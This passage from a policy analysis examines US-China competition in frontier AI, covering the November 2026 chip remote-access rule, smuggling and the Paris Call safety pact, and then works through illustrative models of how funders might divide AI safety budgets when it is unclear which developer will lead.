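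Some of this stability arises because a country with several strong companies needs only one of them to come first. Suppose three equally strong American companies and one Chinese company each release a model, and the Chinese model's expected score is five points lower, about the gap on Epoch's index in August. If the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of three points, the Chinese model has a 12% chance of beating any particular American model but only a 2% chance of beating all three. Americans can therefore be confident that one of their companies will come first without knowing which.

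The United States' lead in computing power is another reason to expect it to stay ahead. New capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the American and Chinese totals both grew at that rate, China would reach today's American total in a little over two years.

Yet the best Chinese models have recently been only four to seven months behind at release. Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap partly by copying methods and using chips more efficiently, and they can also rent computers abroad. American computing power is divided among several companies and many customers, so the national totals overstate any one developer's advantage. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that Chinese models have reached the top five on Arena but have not taken and held first place, and it estimates the remaining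 gap at roughly one release cycle.

Predicting that an American company will be first is therefore much safer than predicting which one. But the entente needs a clear advantage, and a lead of a few months may not be enough.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use chips in other countries. A rule issued on 19 November 2026 restricted that too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. "Significant" means at least 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.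 Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, would reach that threshold. Leading developers train models on 100,000 or more.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

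Chinese developers expect serious delays. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the outlook as similarly bleak.

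Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new Chinese model were no further behind at release than the last. Kimi K3 was four months behind on its release day. If Moonshot were the only Chinese developer and repeated that result every six months, its best model would be seven months behind on average. With a year between releases, the lag would average ten months and reach 16 months just before each release. Other Chinese developers release models in between, so the country's lag should be shorter.

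The chip rule is only one cause of the expected delays. OpenAI and Anthropic have also become better at blocking *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. One of The Business Times' sources blamed these safeguards for part of GLM-5.5's delay, which began before the chip rule could have had much effect. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change the chip rule caused.

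### Smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained chips illegally, though nobody knows how many. Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for the 15 months to June 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $80,000 to $150,000 each, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 21,000 to 40,000 servers. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two customs offices can record the origin or destination of the same shipment differently.

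In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models, and of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. If the accusation is true, Moonshot got within four months of the leaders partly by methods that the US government and American developers are now trying to stop, so China's past lag would be a poor guide to its future lag.

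### Do export controls preserve a lead?

Supporters of export controls say the controls keep China behind. Critics say they push China to build its own chip supply, and that the United States will then lose both its lead in chips and its influence over Chinese developers. Both could be right, because the controls could hold China back until it has built that supply.

There is good evidence that the chip controls already hinder Chinese developers. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot reportedly expects delays, but these haven't happened yet, and companies that want the controls changed have a reason to emphasise the damage.

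Scarcity also encourages developers to do more with fewer chips. On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. The design might be a response to the years of restrictions before this rule, but not to the rule itself, because it would have taken more than four days to develop.

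The effect on China's chip industry is harder to isolate, because China wanted to become self-sufficient long before 2022, and its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015. It also has economic reasons to make its own chips. Epoch AI's Daniel Carey estimates that for every $1,000 spent on final goods and services in China, $15.20 goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States. China would therefore have built more chip factories anyway, but the controls have given its AI companies a stronger reason to buy from them. In 2025 the Chinese government also discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them.

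China's main obstacle is making the most advanced chips in large numbers without the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Netherlands doesn't allow ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, to sell them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype but had not yet made working chips with it. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

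If that is right, export controls could help preserve an American lead until about 2030 and do much less afterwards. Metaculus forecasters' central estimate for the arrival of AGI is also 2030. Both dates are very uncertain, and a two-year delay in either could change whether the controls remain effective until AGI arrives.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, ten days before the chip rule took effect, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies on the first day and said the declaration was open to more. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies:

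| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | The United States, China |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | Google, Meta |

The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only in the earlier list. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions even though the US didn't sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

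The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. All the signers agreed to work on common tests, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no shared limit on acceptable risk. The French safety group CeSIA, which also worked on Bengio's joint-project proposal, said it lacked teeth.

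An earlier pact had stricter terms. In May 2024, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Google and Meta have therefore made safety promises even though they are outside the Paris Call. But several signatories missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their plans, so signing doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promises.

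Two of the three leading developers signed the pact in Paris. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave those two a combined 48% chance of building AGI first, and smaller signers such as Microsoft may add a little to that. So the first company to build AGI is about as likely to be outside the pact as inside it.

Suppose the pact makes a signer ten percentage points more likely to behave well if it leads, and has no effect on other companies. If there is a 48% chance that a signer leads, the pact raises the chance of a well-behaved leader by 4.8 points. A stricter pact might also slow its members down, making outsiders more likely to lead. If a leading signer would behave well 60% of the time under the pact and a leading outsider 30% of the time, each point that signers' chance of leading fell would lower the chance of a well-behaved leader by 0.3 points. A 16-point fall would cancel the pact's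 benefit.

The Paris Call is unlikely to slow anyone much, because OpenAI and Anthropic already do most of what it calls for. For the same reason, ten percentage points probably overestimates its effect on them. The common tests may be the most useful part, since governments and customers could apply them to Google or a Chinese developer even if those companies haven't signed. Incident warnings are less likely to work for companies that haven't joined, because they have no duty to report their failures.

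In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu, also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on limits that no AI system may cross. His signature doesn't commit his company or his government, but it suggests that a pact including China is possible.

### Coalitions whose members change

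The signers of international AI declarations have changed within two years. At an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, 58 countries including China, France and India signed a declaration on open and ethical AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). In November 2026 the United Kingdom signed and China did not. The two texts differ, so this doesn't prove that either country changed its mind about safety, but an adviser who had relied on the 2025 list to predict the 2026 signers would have been wrong about both.

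The British government now wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, which would address the main gap in the Paris Call. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text or block it.

American policy has been no steadier. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for access to chips. In May, after industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China its H200, a much better chip than any China could legally buy before. Less than a year later, his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of chips anywhere in the world and formally cancelled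 most of the Diffusion Rule.

The current rules don't follow the boundary Amodei had in mind, either. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, yet exporters now need a licence to send them advanced chips because the US government fears the chips will end up in China. Governments there may be less willing to join a coalition that treats them as a smuggling risk. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so a forecaster who followed only the Commerce Department could have missed it.

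The entente also assumes that democratic governments and their AI companies will work together. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from military business after the company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. That June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks. Someone betting on an American lead would have counted Anthropic as part of that lead, even though the American government was treating the company as a threat.

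The policy could change again because the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's approach to chip exports. Such oversight could make the controls stricter or better enforced, but Trump can veto new laws and his officials decide who gets a licence. The public can comment on the chip rule until 19 January, so its details may change before its effect on Chinese models is visible.

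## Choosing a strategy without knowing who will lead

Funders and governments have to commit money before they know which developer or coalition will lead. The harm from a wrong guess depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall, whether another developer could use the work, and how easily it can be postponed.

### Dividing a budget among three developers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Only one of three developers, A, B or C, will turn out to matter, with chances of 40%, 35% and 25% respectively. A funder has 3 units of money. Spending x units on the developer that matters cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5√x percentage points, so quadrupling the money only doubles the reduction. Money spent on the other two achieves nothing.

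Putting everything on A, the favourite, gives an expected reduction of 0.40 × 5√3, or 3.46 points. Giving each developer one unit gives a reduction of 5.00 points whoever leads.

The best split does slightly better. For a developer with chance p that already has x units, the expected gain from a little more money is

d/dx (5p√x) = 5p / (2√x)

If this gain were larger at one developer than at another, the funder could do better by moving money there. The gains are therefore equal at the best split, which makes √x proportional to p and spending proportional to p². The squared probabilities are 0.16 for A, 0.1225 for B and 0.0625 for C, which add up to 0.345. A gets 3 × 0.16/0.345 = 1.39 units, B gets 1.07 and C gets 0.54. The expected reduction is 5√(3 × 0.345), or 5.09 points.

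Knowing the odds therefore adds only 0.09 points to what the funder would get from an equal split among the three developers. If she had the odds backwards and C was really the 40% favourite, her odds-based split would yield about 4.75 points, less than an equal split. No forecaster can identify the winner for certain, though that knowledge would add much more, since 3 units on the right developer yield 8.66 points.

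Better estimates of the odds help more when the odds are lopsided. With chances of 60%, 25% and 15%, the best split yields 5.78 points, but putting everything on the favourite yields 5.20, barely more than an equal split. That strategy beats an equal split only if the favourite's chance is above 58%, and Metaculus forecasters gave no company more than about a one-in-three chance.

Funders can also make the mistake of all backing the same company. If three funders with 3 units each put everything on A, their combined expected reduction is 6.00 points. If each backs a different developer, it is 8.66. A funder should therefore find out which developers others have funded, because an extra unit may do more good at a neglected developer than at a well-funded favourite.

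### When small amounts achieve nothing

Splitting works in this example because the first unit at each developer does the most good. Suppose that spending less than 3 units on a developer achieves nothing. Any split then yields zero, and the funder should put everything on A, which yields 3.46 points. If the minimum is 1.5 units, she can back both A and B and get 4.59 points.

Some real activities have such thresholds. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, which a grant half as large might not have secured. Researchers whose methods work only on very large models need enough money to train one, or an agreement with a company that has trained one. Protecting a model from theft can also involve a threshold. An intruder needs only one way in, so a company that secures half its systems may be hardly safer than before.

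Other work can be done on a small budget. One researcher can publish a useful test, and a second can improve it. A funder who claims that her project needs concentrated funding should be able to say what it couldn't do with a third of the money.

Developer-neutral work can also have thresholds. A campaign for a law may spend heavily and achieve very little if the bill falls one vote short.

### Work that helps whoever leads

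A funder who pays for developer-neutral work can't pick the wrong company. If this work is a fraction e as effective as developer-specific work at the right company, spending all 3 units on it yields 8.66e points. That is better than backing only the favourite if e is above 40%, the favourite's chance of being the right developer, and better than the best split if e is above 59%, the square root of 0.345.

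These thresholds apply to a funder who must choose one kind of work. If the two kinds reduce different risks, so that their effects add up, she should pay for both. With e at 50%, neutral work should get 42% of the budget, and the combination yields 6.68 points. The gain would be smaller if both addressed the same problem, because money spent on one would leave less of the problem for the other to solve.

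Most kinds of safety work come in both forms:

| Kind of work | Developer-specific | Developer-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluation tied to one company's internal systems | Common tests that any developer or customer can run |
| Research | Methods built around one company's private models | Published methods tried on models from several companies |
| Grants | Money in return for influence over one company | Support for independent evaluators and universities |
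| Government action | An agreement with one company | A law that covers every large developer |
| Careers | A safety job at one company | A job with a regulator or an independent evaluator |

Some options are harder to classify. METR's work inside Anthropic is specific to that company, though its methods could be used elsewhere. Published interpretability research is neutral between companies but may depend on the transformer architecture. Export controls don't favour any one American company, but they are a bet on the United States.

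A national strategy can also avoid betting on a winner. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and keeping its long-term options open. It doesn't propose winning the race or slowing it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) calls for making resilience and risk management central even to a strategy for competing. A government could follow much of this advice without forecasting which company will lead.

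### Weaknesses of neutral work

Developers can ignore neutral work. Suppose a published safety method is 80% as effective as developer-specific work wherever a developer adopts it. The method would beat the best split only if the eventual leader were at least 73% likely to adopt it. Managers may not listen to a safety team inside the company either, as the history of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows, but an internal team can adapt its work to the model the company is building.

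Neutral measures can also be vague, because many parties have to accept them. The Paris Call, for example, lets each company decide how much independent testing is appropriate. A law can be more precise and is harder to ignore, but it takes longer to pass and may not apply to developers in other countries.

Neutral work can also be dangerous if it succeeds only partly. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes how publishing a safety technique could increase the total risk. Suppose a company would release a system if the chance of catastrophe were below 10%, while the public interest would justify at most 1%. If the risk is 15%, the company holds back. If a published technique then cuts the risk to 8%, the company releases the system and exposes everyone to a danger they would not otherwise have faced. A technique that cut the risk to 0.5% would not cause this harm. The same thing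 can happen inside a single company, but publication lets more developers take the gamble.

Not knowing who will lead is a reason to combine published techniques with tests and laws that affect the decision to release. It is a weak reason to keep techniques secret, since a reckless developer might release its system anyway.

### The value of waiting

The funder could instead wait until she knows which developer matters, then give it all 3 units. If money given late has a fraction k of the effect it would have had earlier, she gets 8.66k points, so waiting beats the best split if k is more than 59%. If she earns 5% a year on the money for four years, the threshold falls to 53%.

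But waiting seldom removes all the uncertainty. If it only changes the odds to 60%, 25% and 15%, money spent later must be at least 88% as effective as money spent now to beat the best split made today. The AI race so far suggests that waiting would leave some uncertainty, since a company that led Arena's leaderboard was usually no longer first six months later.

Money spent late can lose much of its effect, because research takes time and a company that is already far ahead has less need of a grant and less reason to offer anything in return. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending 3% or less. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*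 uses a simpler model and recommends spending about 3% a year once the median forecast for AGI is within a few decades, and nothing while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade.

Both models balance the risk that AGI will arrive before the research is ready against the returns from investing the money. The disagreement over the rate is large, but with Metaculus's central estimate for AGI now at 2030, neither model supports saving all the money. A funder can save the portion whose best use depends on knowing who will lead and spend the rest now. Training researchers is a good use of the money spent now, since they can later move to whichever company matters.

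### Could a bet create the leader it needs?

If early events decide who leads, the funder's own money could change the odds, which she has so far taken as given. Her influence may be cheapest when she knows least about whom to support. Paul David, the economist who made QWERTY famous, described this dilemma in a 1986 paper on "narrow windows" and "blind giants". In his account, governments have only a brief window to influence a contest between technologies at moderate cost, and they are most powerful while they can't yet see which technology deserves support.

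Whether an early push has more effect than a later one depends on the process. In the worked example of Arthur's model, one extra adopter adds ten percentage points to a technology's chance of winning at any time before lock-in, and nothing afterwards. The funder loses nothing by waiting as long as she acts before lock-in, but she can't know when that will be. In a Pólya urn, an earlier push has more effect. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, an extra red ball raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. If it already holds 50 of each, the same ball raises the share only to 50.5%.

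In the budget example, a bet on A alone would beat the best split if the money itself raised A's chance from 40% to more than 59%. It is hard to imagine a philanthropic grant doing that in late 2026. Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion, 2,700 times Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit, outside support and the endorsement it carried could have mattered much more. A government that controls exports or buys on a large scale may still have that kind of influence.

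Past government interventions have had lasting effects, for better and for worse. *Standards battles and public policy*, by Cabral and Kretschmer, describes the US Department of Agriculture's temporary support for a method of pest control that individual farmers had little reason to adopt unless their neighbours did. The support locked in what was apparently the best method available. The American submarine programme's push for light-water reactors, however, may have locked in an inferior technology, and an early bet on an AI company could likewise strengthen the wrong one.

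*Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) rejects the idea that path dependence is an argument for governments to pick winners. People who make early choices usually have sensible reasons, David argues, but they don't foresee what others will build on their work. IBM's engineers were rushing to produce a personal computer and did not consider how much memory people would need to run a word processor, a spreadsheet and a network connection together. A funder who shapes an industry early is likely to have the same difficulty.

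His advice is to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and to pay for better information before making a hard-to-reverse choice. Waiting delays the benefits for people who could gain from a decision now, so the right moment to commit depends on how fast useful information arrives. Liebowitz and Margolis would see less need for governments to hold a market open, because they expect people who can foresee a bad outcome to find ways to avoid it.

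### Backing the technology that is behind

Cabral and Kretschmer formalized David's advice by adding a government to Arthur's model. One of two technologies suits most users better, but the government doesn't know which. It can intervene once by getting some customers to choose a particular technology, for example with a subsidy. A government that cares only about today's users should support the leader right away, so that they benefit from a larger network. One that cares only about future users should wait until a technology is about to lock in, then support the other until the gap between them has halved.

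Supporting the technology that is behind provides a second check on whether the leader is better. If the leader is better, it will probably win anyway, and if it got ahead by luck, the other technology gets another chance. The support halves the gap instead of closing it because the leader is probably ahead on merit.

Suppose two technologies compete, 60% of customers prefer the better one, and a technology locks in the market once it leads by six customers. Without intervention, the better technology wins 92% of the time. The government can raise this to 96%, without needing to know which technology is better, by waiting until one leads by six and then paying three customers to choose the other.

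Mobile phone standards in the 1990s show the drawbacks that both committing early and waiting can have. European authorities imposed one standard early, and phones spread faster there and worked across more networks. American regulators let several standards compete, which preserved CDMA as an option. The early differences faded, and the next generation in both places used CDMA, which had won in the United States.

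For AI safety, this supports measures that make it easy for customers to switch providers, and safety tools that work with several companies' models. It gives less support to subsidising whichever AI company is behind. The technology that users prefer may not be the safest, and a close race can make developers less cautious, as Anthropic's weakened promise to delay dangerous work suggests. Keeping the contest open gives outsiders time to learn which company deserves trust, but it may also make every company behave worse.

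### Robust decision making

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method RAND analysts developed for comparing plans without first agreeing on a forecast. Analysts start with the plans rather than, as is usual, with a best estimate of the future. They simulate each plan in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They look for a plan that does acceptably in most of those futures, even if another plan would be better in the likeliest one.

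Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that searching for predictions can be dangerous in problems such as climate change. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes applying exploratory modeling to AI, using thousands of computer-generated scenarios instead of preparing in detail for the one to three most likely ones.

The budget example is small enough to do by hand. Add a fourth future, in which the developer that matters is one the funder had never considered, and assume that neutral work is half as effective as developer-specific work. The table gives the reduction in risk, in percentage points:

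| Plan | A matters | B matters | C matters | Another developer matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best split among A, B and C | 5.90 | 5.16 | 3.69 | 0 |
| Everything on neutral work | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Half on neutral work, the rest shared equally | 6.60 | 6.60 | 6.60 | 3.06 |

If the funder wants at least 3 points in every future, only the last two plans are acceptable. The mixed plan does better in the first three futures, provided that the effects of the two kinds of work add up. But it has almost no margin in the fourth, where it falls short if neutral work is less than 49% as effective as specific work. Funding only neutral work remains acceptable down to 35%. The funder should therefore check whether developers are using the neutral work, which matters more to her plan than small changes in the odds.

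Probabilities still matter with this method. Someone has to decide which futures to include and what counts as acceptable, and including a very unlikely future could rule out a good plan. Putting everything into neutral work does better on average than the best split only if the chance that an unconsidered developer will lead is above 15%. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 19% chance that a company other than Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI would build AGI first, so a funder who backs only those three is leaving out a significant possibility.

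### Signs that should change the plan

A robust plan also includes decisions about when to revise it. The funder chooses the signs in advance, while she has no recent success or failure to explain away. For AI, they might look like this, with thresholds that are suggestions only:

| What to watch | Sign of a change | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Length of leads | One company stays first on Epoch's index for a year | Shift some of the money towards safety work at that company |
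| Computing power | One developer's capacity grows much faster than its rivals', and they can't buy more chips | Prepare for a lasting lead before it appears in test scores |
| Automated research | Outside evaluators find a much larger speed-up at one developer than at the others | Spend the reserve early |
| Customers | Far fewer firms pay for more than one developer's models | Push for rules that make switching easier |
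| Technical approach | A leading model stops reasoning in readable language | Move money from monitoring written reasoning to interpretability and limits on actions |
| Conduct | A developer stops an outside evaluator from publishing | Reconsider any bet that relies on that developer's caution |

Each sign needs a measure that someone other than the developer can check, which OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project lacked.

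One sign is rarely decisive. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 20% chance that leads in capability have begun to reinforce themselves. If they have, she gives the leading company a 60% chance of staying in front for a year. If leads are no more durable than OpenAI's have been, its chance of doing so is 13%. Seeing a company lead for a year should then raise her estimate that leads reinforce themselves from 20% to 54%. That justifies moving some of the money, but she would still be wrong almost half the time if she treated the contest as over.

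Some signs of a decisive lead may appear too late to be useful. A year-long lead takes a year to observe, and if AI is speeding up research, the leader might be too far ahead to catch by then. Computing power and research speed should give earlier warning, but the companies hold most of the evidence, and METR has measured the speed-up only at Anthropic. Funders and governments who want to notice a decisive lead in time therefore need to get outside evaluators access to several developers now, while the leading companies are still close.
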